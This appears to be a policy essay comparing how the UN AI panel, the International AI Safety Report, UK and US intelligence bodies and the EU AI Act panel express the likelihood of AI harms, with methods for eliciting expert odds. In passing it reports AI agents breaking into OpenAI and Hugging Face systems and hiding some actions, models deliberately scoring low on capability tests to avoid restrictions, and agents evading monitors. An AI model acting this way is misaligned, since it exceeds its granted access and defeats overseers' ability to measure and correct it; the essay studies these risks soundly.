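The same authors printed odds on other questions. In one pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI progress in the next few years would squeeze six years of advances, those of 2018 to 2024, into two. The median answer was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. The estimate rose to 18% on the assumption that AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long projects. (This is presumably the superforecasters' figure, since the experts started higher.)

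Forecasts of faster AI research are the closest Bengio and colleagues' report comes to giving the probability of a danger, because faster research would leave less time to make AI systems safe. The report also cites a median forecast that AI will use 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030, but it gives no figure for the chance of losing control of AI.

In one of the forecasts, experts gave an even chance that AI models would reach 75% by 2030 on undergraduate-level problems from the FrontierMath test. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported a top score of 88% in 2026. The two figures may not cover exactly the same problems, but the experts clearly underestimated how fast the models would improve.

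For the longer term, Bengio and colleagues rely on four scenarios from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Each scenario describes what AI might be able to do in 2030 and compares AI's progress to that of an older technology.

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly do tasks that take people hours, but unreliably | Airliner speeds, which levelled off around 1960 |
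| Progress slows | Useful assistants that can handle longer, structured tasks | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Expert collaborators that complete many month-long professional tasks | Moore's law |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive work | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

The OECD calls all four scenarios plausible, and Bengio and colleagues say experts disagree about which is most likely. Neither gives probabilities. The scenarios can still help a government test a policy. For example, a safety law that works only if progress stalls is probably a bad law, however likely each scenario is. But they do not help much in deciding how much to spend, because "plausible" could mean a 2% chance of the fourth scenario or a 40% chance, and a country should prepare very differently in each case.

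New evidence has also made one of the OECD's scenarios look less likely. In the first scenario, AI progress runs into fundamental limits after 2025. By July 2026 the UN panel had reported that progress had not slowed and might be speeding up, so this scenario now requires a fairly sudden halt. If the OECD had given each scenario a 25% chance, it could lower that figure for the first and raise it for the others. Because it called each one "plausible" instead, it has no obvious way to reflect the new evidence short of deleting the scenario.

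### The UN panel's report of July 2026

In the gravest sentence of its executive summary, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote that the gap between AI capabilities and methods of managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The panel gave no probability and did not specify which outcome it meant. Its examples range from fraud and disinformation to biotechnology and the control of highly autonomous systems. No single probability could cover all of these, since criminals already use AI for fraud but nobody has yet used it to start a pandemic. The panel would therefore have to specify an outcome before it could estimate a probability.

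The panel also wrote that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will not violate instructions. This sounds stronger but is less informative, because a missing guarantee is compatible with a failure rate of one in a million or one in two. Engineers cannot guarantee that an airliner will not crash, and people sensibly board it anyway. The panel then made a much more useful point, that agents have already violated instructions in a growing number of cases.

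The panel is more willing to say which way the risk is moving than how large it is. It wrote that the risk of losing control grows as people give AI systems more agency. It also wrote that developers reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code, and that the resulting feedback loop makes loss of control more likely. Both claims are reasonable, but they are of limited use to a reader who doesn't know how large the risk was to begin with.

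Its account of the future has three stages and no dates:

- In the short term, the panel expects larger models, widespread use of reasoning models, and early agents that handle real-world tasks.
- In the medium term, it expects models that reason about causes, coordinated networks of agents, mature tools for inspecting the inside of models, and established governance frameworks.
- In the long term, it expects agents that organise and improve themselves, and an "exponential acceleration" of the technology.

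Most of the short-term stage had arrived by the time the panel published it. Parts of the long-term stage had arguably begun too, since the panel reports that AI contributes to AI research. The medium-term stage oddly includes established governance frameworks, as though they were a technical advance that will arrive in due course, yet the rest of the panel's report is largely about how far governance has fallen behind. A reader could take this as a forecast that the problem will solve itself before the most dangerous systems appear.

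News outlets could not give a clearer timetable because the panel's own was vague. GDN Online reported that the panel foresees self-improving AI "over time".

The panel did publish a forecast for a specific year in its chapter on the economy. Economists, AI researchers and superforecasters had estimated how much AI would add to the growth of US productivity, measured by output per unit of labour and capital. Their median was about 1.2% a year by 2030, or 1.9% to 2% if AI advances quickly. The panel was evidently willing to report outside forecasts that mix expert judgment with a good deal of guesswork. It could also have reported the probabilities of catastrophe that the Forecasting Research Institute collected in its 2022 tournament. Those forecasters had underestimated AI progress, which would have been a good reason to add a caution but not obviously a reason to omit the figures.

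The panel urged action, even though its mandate is to be policy-relevant but not prescriptive. It called AI agents "a step change that demands action", and wrote that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems and that rules on liability and incident reporting need to take account of agents. These are recommendations by any ordinary standard, though not detailed proposals. The mandate may have kept the panel from stating them openly, in a list that governments could accept or reject.

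The people who presented the report went further than the report itself. Global Issues' *‘The science is here’* (2026) quotes the panel's co-chair, Maria Ressa, as saying that the risks to societies, security and the human species were already "too high". That is a judgment about how much risk is acceptable, and the report contains nothing so blunt. In a UN press release, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, described the findings on unequal benefits as "independently verified", although the panel had reviewed other people's research rather than verified it.

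In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects to the panel's wording for a reason other than caution, which is that its definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train it. The panel defines AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio compares this with earlier OECD and EU definitions and sees a drift away from human developers. He also points out that the panel contradicts itself, because elsewhere it traces harm mainly to design and deployment decisions. This matters for warnings because a minister who hears that AI "may" do something terrible needs to know whose behaviour to change.

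### The brief of September 2026

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without a person directing each step. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI made this incident the subject of its first short report, the *Thematic Brief on AI Agents*, published on 21 September.

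The brief is the best test so far of whether a scientific body can warn about AI in time. It came out two months after OpenAI disclosed the breach, about as long as an IPCC working group would need just to invite authors. The panel drew on disclosures by both companies, an independent investigation by METR and wider research. It released an unedited version so that world leaders could have it during the UN General Assembly's main week, and two days later Bengio attended a Security Council meeting on AI and international security.

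The panel wrote after a break-in, but it was early in arguing that the same mechanisms could cause more serious harm in more capable agents. It carefully separated what the incident showed from what might happen later.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control. On the marginalisation or extinction of humanity, it wrote, "No reliable estimate of these outcomes' likelihood is available" (quoted in Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026, *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*). This is an improvement on the unqualified "may" used in July, which readers could take to mean that the odds were low. In the press release, the panel added that its uncertainty was not evidence that AI systems would stay controllable.

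The sentence before it is less satisfactory. The panel wrote that some experts consider such outcomes plausible while others dismiss them as highly unlikely. These positions need not conflict, since someone who puts the chance of human extinction at 3% could call it both plausible and highly unlikely. On the British intelligence scale, "highly unlikely" means a 10% to 20% chance, which would be very high for experts who are dismissing the risk. Readers therefore can't tell whether the experts disagree deeply or hardly at all.

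The panel used stronger wording on its web page and in its press release than in its brief. In the brief, it presented practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options without recommending any. On the web page, it called the incident "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of one route to loss of control. In the press release, it said that the traditional model of safeguarding was "unravelling", and one member, the AI engineer Qinghua Lu, said that "we need to" adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones.

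News coverage presented the recommendation as official. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) carried the UN's own news story, which reported that the panel had called for safeguards to be adapted. Xinhua's *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026) kept closer to the press release and reported a warning. The brief therefore worked as a call for action, even though it was written to avoid making one. This is convenient for the panel, but a careful minister cannot tell whether the 40 scientists want stronger safeguards or only one of them and a headline writer do.

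The wording also shifted in Bengio's own summary. He said that researchers had long named three conditions for loss of control, and that this summer "all three came together in a real system, not a laboratory". These resemble the three conditions in his February report, but the first is easier to meet. The February version required AI systems to have abilities that could undermine human control altogether, while the September version required only the ability to pursue a misaligned goal. The incident met the September standard but not the February one, since people stopped it.

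A grading scheme might have made this easier to see. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes a scale on which level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, level 4 covers widespread incidents, strategic concealment or measurable harm, and level 5 means that control has fundamentally failed. The summer's incident would be hard to place on this scale because it was one incident at one developer, which suggests level 2, but the agents hid some of what they did and breached another company's systems, which suggests level 4. Still, the panel could have told readers that the incident fell between those two levels and was nowhere near level 5, which the word "unravelling" does not convey.

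### Misalignment or corporate misbehaviour

Tucker and colleagues thought the brief blamed the wrong party. They asked why the panel had picked this incident at all, and why it treated a failure of secure design and oversight as a new kind of risk. In their view, the system "did exactly what it was built to do." If a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways to reach it and enforces few rules, it should expect harmful shortcuts.

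Tucker and colleagues also objected to the panel's language, because they regard the text that agents produce as plausible output, not a record of intentions. The panel explained that words such as "goal" and "cheat" were shorthand for observable behaviour. But it then compared the agents' reasoning to a human psychological pattern, and wrote that agents had willingly risked getting no reward to benefit the group. The criticism seems right. Bengio and colleagues were more careful in February, when they defined deception and similar abilities purely by systems' outputs and the effects of those outputs.

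Tucker and colleagues' most practical complaint was about remedies. They would rather base action on corporate liability, which already exists, than on a catastrophic scenario that scientists dispute. They argued that a government can hold a company responsible for a break-in without first settling the odds of human extinction. The panel had discussed liability but stressed its difficulties, such as proving what caused a loss and deciding what counts as reasonable care.

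In its press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI conceded that the "immediate lesson" was that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. In its brief, the panel traced the agents' behaviour to deliberate corporate choices about training, testing and access, a passage that Tucker and colleagues quote. So the panel did not present the agents as having gone wrong on their own.

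Bengio and colleagues explain that a model can become misaligned when the goal its developers give it is an imperfect stand-in for what they want. The critics' account closely fits this description, since the system broke into another company by doing exactly what its training rewarded. The company may have built the system badly and the model may also be misaligned, just as a court can hold a factory owner liable for an explosion while engineers still need to learn why the boiler burst.

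If weak security was the only cause, better security should end such incidents. But if training also teaches agents to get around obstacles, more capable agents will keep finding new gaps after engineers close the old ones. Governments could learn which explanation is right within a year or two by watching companies that have tightened their security. The panel would have made its warning stronger by stating this prediction.

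Liability also makes a company careful only up to the amount it can pay, a limit that the panel mentioned and the critics underrate. A company worth $50 billion loses the same amount whether its system causes $50 billion or $5 trillion of damage, so it has too little reason to prevent the larger disaster. Liability would probably work well for a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, though, and the critics have a good case that the panel gave liability too little attention.

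Other criticism concerns who wrote the warning. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reports that the panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose technology it assesses. Such ties would not make the panel's account of the incident false, and readers can check that account against METR's investigation. The ties matter more for judgments that nobody can check yet, such as how serious the wider danger is. If the panel one day publishes odds of a catastrophe, it will need readers to trust it considerably more than they must when it summarises an incident.

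### British and American estimates

Intelligence agencies have been more willing to attach likelihoods, but mostly to other questions. In May 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, published *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. It used the British probability yardstick, so readers can convert its likelihood terms into numerical ranges.

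| Judgment | Term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI will make parts of cyber intrusion more effective, and attacks more frequent and intense | Almost certain | 95% or more |
| More states and other groups will gain AI-enabled tools for intrusion | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Critical systems will become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defences do not keep pace | Realistic possibility | 40% to under 50% |
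| **Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks will happen by 2027** | **Unlikely** | **25–35%** |

The first two judgments have held up well. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported in July 2026 that the best models could reproduce known software flaws in 83% of the tasks on one test, up from 23% a year earlier. Criminals had used AI to help with real attacks. All of this supports the direction of change the NCSC expected, though it is better evidence about what AI can do than about how often attackers succeed.

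The third judgment is harder to score because the NCSC made it conditional on defences failing to keep pace. Defenders have used the same models to find and repair flaws. In April 2026 the developers of the Firefox browser fixed 423 security bugs, compared with about 20 to 30 a month in 2025. If defences have kept pace, the judgment does not apply. It seems more likely that they have kept pace for browsers but not for hospital computers, in which case whether the judgment applies depends on which systems count as critical.

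The fourth judgment looks less accurate. In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into real companies' systems without anyone directing the individual steps. It is debatable whether this was a fully automated advanced attack, because no attacker had chosen the target. Even if it was, one such event is only weak evidence against analysts who had given it a chance of roughly 30%.

The wording deserves more criticism than the probability. An official who read in 2025 that fully automated attacks were "unlikely" would probably have felt relieved and moved on. Yet a 30% chance of such attacks within two years is far above the threshold for most precautions. A body that publishes odds can still fail to warn people if it expresses those odds in a word that most people find reassuring.

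The NCSC also framed its judgments around people who use AI to attack others. The summer's incident was an intrusion with no human attacker. It did not quite fit what the NCSC was assessing or what scientists usually mean by loss of control. Cyber analysts and AI safety researchers could each have thought it was the other group's subject.

In the 2025 edition of their annual public threat assessment, the US intelligence agencies judged that China "almost certainly" has a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. "Almost certainly" applies only to the claim that the strategy exists, and the agencies did not say how likely it is to succeed. They also judged that the Chinese military probably plans to use language models to create fake news and imitate people online.

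These are typical intelligence questions about what a rival wants and intends to do. The published assessment does not list loss of control among the threats. One explanation is that the agencies' job is to watch adversaries, and an American company's model is not an adversary in the usual sense. The subject may also be covered in classified work, since the agencies publish only what they can make public.

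The American agencies had come closer to the UN panel's central warning in their 2023 edition, when they wrote that new technologies, particularly AI and biotechnology, were spreading faster than companies and governments could prevent dangerous outcomes. The panel issued nearly the same warning more than three years later, and neither gave a probability. The difference between their traditions appears when analysts can ask a narrower question than whether AI is advancing faster than its safeguards.

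### What the AI Security Institute measures

Of the official bodies, the UK AI Security Institute has the least need to be cautious about evidence, because it produces its own. In December 2025 it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on two years of tests on more than 30 models. The best models could complete about half of the institute's apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024. Its testers had found ways around the safeguards of every system they tried, although this had become much harder for some types of misuse.

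Findings on AI self-replication show how much wording matters. The institute tested models on simplified versions of the steps an AI system would need to take to copy itself onto other computers. Success rates rose from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. Two months later, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current models could not reliably complete key steps of self-replication, such as passing cloud companies' identity checks. They drew partly on earlier tests by the same institute, in which models did well at obtaining computing power but were less consistent at other tasks.

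The rise in models' success rate on simplified tasks "from 5% to 60% in two years" is consistent with the finding that they "cannot reliably complete key steps." A model that succeeds 60% of the time is not reliable, and a chain of several steps fails if any one of them does. With five independent steps at 60% each, the whole chain would succeed about 8% of the time. But the first finding describes the trend and sounds alarming, while the second describes the present and sounds reassuring. A government that needs two years to prepare should pay more attention to the trend.

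These figures describe what happens when testers give a model a task, not the probability of harm. To estimate that probability, someone would still have to judge how often a model would attempt the task in real use and whether anyone would stop it. The institute is probably as well placed as anyone to make that judgment, but its trend report does not include one.

Test scores can also be too low. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models scored worse than usual on tests of their abilities when told that high scores would lead to restrictions on their deployment. A model that scores low on a dangerous task may therefore still be able to do it.

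### How the documents score

An official body can be unable to speak early, give probabilities, go beyond what its members agree on, or urge action. The table scores each document on what it contains, which is fairer than scoring it on what it might have been allowed to contain.

| Document | Early | Odds of serious harm | Beyond agreement | Urges action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report, February 2026 | Partly | No, only for AI progress | Partly | No |
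| UN panel's report, July 2026 | Partly | No | No | **Yes** |
| UN panel's brief, September 2026 | **Yes** | No, but with a reason | Partly | No |
| NCSC assessment, May 2025 | **Yes** | **Yes** | No | No |
| US threat assessment, 2025 | Only on rivals | Only on rivals' plans | No | No |
| AI Security Institute's trend report, December 2025 | **Yes** | No, only test results | Not applicable | No |

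Some of these scores are debatable. The International AI Safety Report gets "partly" for earliness because Bengio and colleagues described the conditions for loss of control months before the summer's incident, but also said that current systems lacked the necessary abilities. The UN's July report came before any catastrophe, but it gives no dates that a government could plan around. Both the Safety Report and the September brief describe disagreement among experts in general, but don't say who on their own teams disagreed.

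Neither of the two intelligence documents contains a named dissent, although American agencies print such dissents in some national estimates. Perhaps everyone agreed, or perhaps the public versions leave out the disputes. On this measure, the two documents are no more open about disagreement than the scientific reports, and the UN panel at least acknowledges that its members need not endorse every point.

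The intelligence tradition clearly does better only in the column on odds, and its advantage there is narrow. The NCSC gave the chance of a serious harm by a stated date, in terms that readers can convert into numbers and check. It could do this because it asked about a fairly specific kind of cyberattack over two years. None of the six documents, whether written by scientists or intelligence analysts, gives a probability for loss of control.

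## Ways to let a scientific body warn

An AI panel that wanted to publish the probability of losing control of AI could ask each member for an estimate. Combining the estimates is harder, because a simple average gives a very overconfident member as much weight as one who recognizes how little anyone knows, and the panel can't tell them apart by their credentials.

### Weighting experts by test questions

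The mathematician Roger Cooke and his colleagues proposed a way to tell them apart in 1988. It is a kind of structured expert judgment, a procedure that collects probabilities from experts separately and combines them by a fixed rule. As Colson and Cooke explain in *Expert Elicitation* (2018), it works in five steps:

1. Analysts write the target questions, which a government wants answered, and some test questions from the same field. The experts don't know the answers to the test questions, but the analysts do or soon will.
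2. For every question, each expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true answer 90% of the time.
3. Analysts score each expert on how well the estimates and ranges matched the true answers to the test questions, and on how narrow the ranges were.
4. They multiply the two scores to get the expert's weight. An expert whose accuracy falls below a cutoff gets no weight at all.
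5. They use the weights to combine the experts' answers to the target questions.

The accuracy score is roughly the chance that a well-calibrated expert would do at least as badly as the expert being scored through bad luck. On ten test questions, a well-calibrated expert should expect one true answer to fall outside their ranges. Three or more will fall outside about 7% of the time, and five or more only 0.2% of the time. An expert can't make up for poor accuracy with narrow ranges, because within a study narrowness scores typically differ by a factor of about three, while accuracy scores differ by a factor of thousands or more.

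Colson and Cooke looked at 33 studies with about 320 experts, all established in their fields. Only 87 of the experts passed the usual test of statistical accuracy, which requires a score of at least 0.05, and about a third scored below 0.0001. Most studies had at least one accurate expert, but colleagues are bad at identifying them because their ratings of one another reflect experience and publications rather than performance. This is a problem for AI panels, which choose members largely for their experience and publications. When researchers held back some of the test questions to check the method, weighting experts by performance beat weighting them equally in 26 of the 33 studies.

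*Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to the ice that the IPCC had left out of its 2007 projections. In early 2018, the researchers brought together 22 experts in two workshops, in Washington and near London. The experts discussed the questions as a group and then answered them alone, including 16 test questions. The researchers used only the answers of the eight experts who scored well enough on the test questions. They then added estimates of the other causes of sea-level rise, such as the expansion of warming water.

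| Warming by 2100 | Median rise | 17–83% range | 5–95% range | Rise with a 1% chance of being exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 69 cm | 49–98 cm | 36–126 cm | 163 cm |
| **5°C** | **111 cm** | **79–174 cm** | **62–238 cm** | **329 cm** |

A coastal city can use these numbers. Take the city that should build a higher sea wall if the chance of a rise above 1.5 metres is more than 5%. With 5°C of warming the chance is over 17%, so it should build. With 2°C the chance is between 1% and 5%, so it should probably wait. (Local sea level differs from the global average, and somebody still has to judge how much warming to expect.)

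Bamber and colleagues also asked experts whether extreme ice losses would occur together. When three ice sheets each have a 5% chance of an extreme loss, the chance that all three have one is 1 in 8,000 if the losses are independent and 1 in 20 if they always occur together. The experts thought the ice sheets were partly linked, which raised the estimates by roughly 15%. An AI panel would face the same problem when judging safeguards. Three monitors that each miss 5% of dangerous actions give excellent protection if they fail independently, but a model that has learned to evade one may well evade all three.

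The method takes time, and good test questions are hard to write. It can also embarrass eminent people. The best-scoring combination in the ice study would have used only two of the 22 experts, so Bamber and colleagues chose a looser cutoff to represent both workshops, and lost very little accuracy. A UN panel would need a similar compromise, since the General Assembly would be unlikely to accept a result that gave every member from one continent zero weight.

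AI suits the method better than ice does in one respect, because new test results appear every month. Analysts could ask the panel to predict how next quarter's models will score on a biology test, or how many security bugs a browser's developers will fix, and grade the predictions within the year. But someone who is good at predicting test scores may have no special insight into catastrophes. Colson and Cooke also note that when an outcome depends heavily on how people behave, there may be no predictive expertise to find. This may apply to AI, because much of the risk depends on what companies do.

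### What 272 experts said about AI

Researchers have already used a simpler method to estimate the probability of AI catastrophes. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing one another's anonymous answers and reasons. For each of 24 risks, the experts spread 100 points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each level was over the following five years. They did this once assuming that nobody adds new safeguards and once assuming that companies and governments take practical, cost-effective steps.

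| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, no new safeguards | With practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| AI systems pursuing the wrong goals | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 17% | 7% |

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe without new safeguards, and none of them less than 5% even with safeguards. No official AI panel has published anything like this. A finance minister could at least begin to argue from these numbers, since cutting the chance of catastrophe from 21.5% to 12% would be worth a great deal of money.

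A careful official might decline to base a budget on these ratings, and there are good reasons for that caution. The 272 experts answered no test questions, so nobody knows which of them were well calibrated. Some had volunteered, and Saeri and colleagues admit that volunteers may worry more than their peers. Each expert rated only the risks in their own specialism, where concern may be highest.

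The definition of a catastrophe is very broad. It covers more than a million deaths, but also a financial loss of more than $100 billion or comparable damage to things like democracy. Hurricane Katrina did over $100 billion of damage. An expert who expects an expensive cyberattack and one who expects a plague could both put the probability of a catastrophe at 20%.

The estimates also look odd when combined. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the estimates this way, because the risks overlap and they never asked for the total. But not asking is part of the problem, because experts who each rated a few risks had no occasion to notice what their answers implied together.

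Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower figures, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. They used a much stricter definition, in one case 800 million deaths, so the two sets of numbers don't directly contradict each other. The order of the risks in the survey is probably more reliable than the percentages, though even the order depends on comparing answers from different groups of people.

### An alert by majority vote

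A panel can also warn without estimating odds. Under the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, a scientific panel of 60 independent experts can send the European Commission a "qualified alert" about a single AI model.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), to warn, the panel needs only "reason to suspect" either that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or that it is powerful enough to meet the law's conditions for "systemic risk". The law presumes a model meets those conditions if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Suspicion is a far lower standard than the established findings of a scientific assessment. But the first ground requires a concrete risk, so a general worry that safeguards are falling behind capabilities, which was the UN panel's central warning, would not qualify.

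The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out what happens next:

1. Members may start preparing an alert on their own initiative.
2. At least a simple majority of all the members must vote for it.
3. The panel sends the alert, with its facts and reasons, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on these models.
4. The AI Office has two weeks to act or close the alert, though it can first ask for more information, and the two weeks run only from a complete alert.
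5. If it acts, it can demand documents from the developer, test the model or request measures to reduce the risk.

Requiring a simple majority is close to sensible for a large group of independent experts. But the rule requires a majority of all members, not just of those who vote, so a member who doesn't reply counts against the alert. Suppose a model is dangerous and each member who studies the case has a 70% chance of recognizing the danger, as in the example of the five experts. If all 60 members vote, there is a 99.9% chance that at least 31 will back the alert. That chance falls to 63% if 45 vote, and to under 1% if only 35 do.

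Turnout could easily be low, because most members have university jobs and the Commission pays them only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, not for alerts they start themselves. The regulation lets the panel adopt a silence procedure, under which a proposal normally passes unless someone objects in time. This would get around low turnout, but it would also make false alarms easier.

With the support of a third of its members, the panel can ask the Commission to demand information from an AI company, which the UN's panel and Bengio's team can't do. The Commission can refuse, and only the three panel members assigned to the task may see what the company hands over. The other 57 might then have to vote on an alert whose main evidence they can't read.

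The alert seems to have played no public role so far. The Commission had planned to rely on it early. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, reported that alerts would help the Commission monitor AI models for a year, until it gained full investigative powers in August 2026. But the Commission did not announce the panel's members until 1 June 2026, so nobody could send an alert for the first ten of those twelve months. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers had lost control of models. Its members first met in person on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

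The European Commission's *ai scientific panel* page, updated on 5 November, mentions no alert. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because the regulation doesn't list alerts among the documents to be published. The Commission can also ask questions without an alert. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission has been questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

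Confidentiality may be the largest drawback of this design. It protects companies from false rumours, and it probably makes members more willing to vote for an alert based only on suspicion. But a confidential alert warns only the Commission, so a hospital that uses the model, or a minister outside the EU, would learn of the danger only if the Commission chose to disclose it.

### One body to forecast and one to confirm

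*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued that no single institution could do everything governments want from an AI assessment. Including every country wins political support but slows the work. Relying on peer-reviewed research makes a report more rigorous but excludes the newest data, which companies hold. Covering more subjects interests more governments but gives them more to disagree about.

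Pouget and colleagues proposed two reports. The UN would produce a broad one every few years, with governments closely involved, as they are at the IPCC. Independent scientists outside the UN would write a faster, annual report on the risks of advanced AI. Pouget and colleagues advised against a purely scientist-led process at the UN because it might dilute the content on risk without gaining the legitimacy that government involvement brings.

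The UN then created something close to what Carnegie had advised against. Half of Carnegie's worry, that the UN panel would say too little about catastrophic risk, looks mistaken so far, since critics complain that it says too much. The other half looks better founded, since the United States voted against the panel's members. There are now two annual reports by independent scientists, but none negotiated by governments. Forecasting would not have been the main purpose of either report Carnegie proposed.

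Famine monitoring divides the work in another way. The Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), which the US government set up in 1985, forecasts hunger up to about eight months ahead. The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification, a partnership of governments, UN agencies and aid groups, grades how bad hunger is on a five-phase scale. Its analysts work by consensus, and a small committee of independent experts reviews any finding of famine, the worst phase. The two bodies aren't fully separate, since FEWS NET uses the same scale and belongs to the partnership.

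An area is in famine only when at least a fifth of households face an extreme lack of food, at least 30% of young children are acutely malnourished, and at least two people in every 10,000 are dying each day. By the time anyone can confirm this, many people have died. In Somalia in 2011, around half of the roughly 260,000 deaths came before the declaration of famine in July, although forecasters had been warning since the previous year. A famine declaration is hard to deny, but it comes too late to prevent many of the deaths that acting on a forecast could prevent.

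In Sudan in 2024, the two parts worked together fairly well. FEWS NET analysed conditions in camps for displaced people near the city of El Fasher. The review committee examined that analysis and a separate one by the partnership's Sudanese group, and on 1 August it confirmed famine in the Zamzam camp. Sudan's government disputed this. In December the government suspended its participation in the system, but the committee still published its finding of famine in more places the next day.

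The two bodies disagreed about Gaza. At the end of May 2024, FEWS NET judged that the north had possibly, and perhaps probably, passed the famine thresholds in April. The committee reviewed the same analysis in June and found the evidence too uncertain to support that conclusion, but stressed that people were suffering terribly whether or not the word "famine" applied. Governments could use the disagreement as an excuse to wait. Still, each body was doing its job, FEWS NET by judging on thin evidence and the committee by demanding more, and FEWS NET's doubtful judgment did not damage the committee's standing. The committee confirmed famine in part of Gaza in August 2025.

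Political pressure fell mostly on the forecaster. In December 2024, FEWS NET again warned of famine in northern Gaza, and the US ambassador to Israel publicly attacked its population figures. The US aid agency, which funded FEWS NET, asked it to withdraw the warning, and it did. The figures were genuinely in dispute, so the request may have had some scientific basis, but outsiders couldn't easily tell whether it did. In January 2025, a freeze on US foreign aid took FEWS NET offline for months.

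An AI version might have one body publish odds every quarter while a panel uses fixed criteria to confirm how serious an incident has been. The famine system suggests that the forecaster needs several funders, none of whom can shut it down. An independent forecaster would be hard to find. The UK AI Security Institute belongs to a government that wants AI investment, and METR needs AI companies' permission to see their most important evidence.

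### Printing the members' own forecasts

AI panels could also make room for warnings in the reports they already write. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, is a good model. Four times a year, it publishes a chart that shows each policymaker's interest rate forecast as an anonymous dot. Its public statements also name anyone who voted against a decision and briefly give their reason.

An AI panel could copy this in three steps. Before discussing a draft, members would privately submit probabilities for about ten defined events, including some whose outcomes would be known within a year. The panel would publish every number without names in an annex, along with how many members declined to give one. Any member who still objected to a finding could sign a short dissent.

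The panel should print every expert's estimate because a summary can hide the warning. Suppose that four of 40 experts give a 20% chance of serious damage from an escaped AI system and the other 36 give 1%. Their median is 1% and their average is 2.9%. If a precaution costs 2% of the damage it would prevent, a minister who reads the median will reject it and one who reads the average will adopt it. Neither would know that the panel had split into two camps, which is what they most need to ask about. Colson and Cooke warn against the related mistake of averaging the ends of experts' ranges instead of their full distributions, because this gives narrower ranges that perform considerably worse.

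Parts of this already exist in AI. The 2024 interim edition of Bengio's report included Ireland's objections, and the 2026 edition included outside forecasts of AI progress. No panel has yet published its own odds of serious harm alongside its findings.

The main drawback of publishing members' individual estimates is that readers would choose the one they liked. Newspapers would print the highest and lobbyists the lowest, and the panel's careful text might get less attention than either. Named dissents also carry a danger familiar from the dispute over the origin of COVID-19, that a member may be speaking for a government. Anonymous estimates avoid that problem, but readers can't tell whether the lowest ones come from people who work for AI companies.

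### Objections to giving odds

The doubt about putting odds on unprecedented events applies to all these methods. Saeri and colleagues found that their experts disagreed more about risks with no record of past cases, including AI systems with the wrong goals. The ice-sheet example only partly answers this doubt, because glaciologists have more evidence. Colson and Cooke's test is whether a field has relevant expertise and related measurements. They would reject a question about the behaviour of a god but accept one about how poisonous a new substance is to humans, because animal studies help answer it.

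By that test, only some questions about loss of control are ready for numerical estimates. Testers can already measure how often agents evade a monitor, so experts could reasonably estimate how many such incidents will occur next year and how long the worst will last. The chance of human extinction is much closer to guesswork. A panel could give odds for the first kind of event, and for extinction publish its members' widely scattered guesses with a plain statement that no data support them. A panel chair might hesitate to do this because many readers will skip the statement. That is a real drawback, but saying only that extinction "may" happen has one too, because readers can't tell how likely the panel thinks it is.

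Experts with a stake in the answer are a problem for any of these designs. The EU bars panel members from working for AI providers or having contracts with them that could affect their independence. On the UN's panel, four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. The EU's rule is better, though it excludes people with first-hand knowledge of unreleased models. It also allows a researcher whose nonprofit would raise more money if the public were more frightened.

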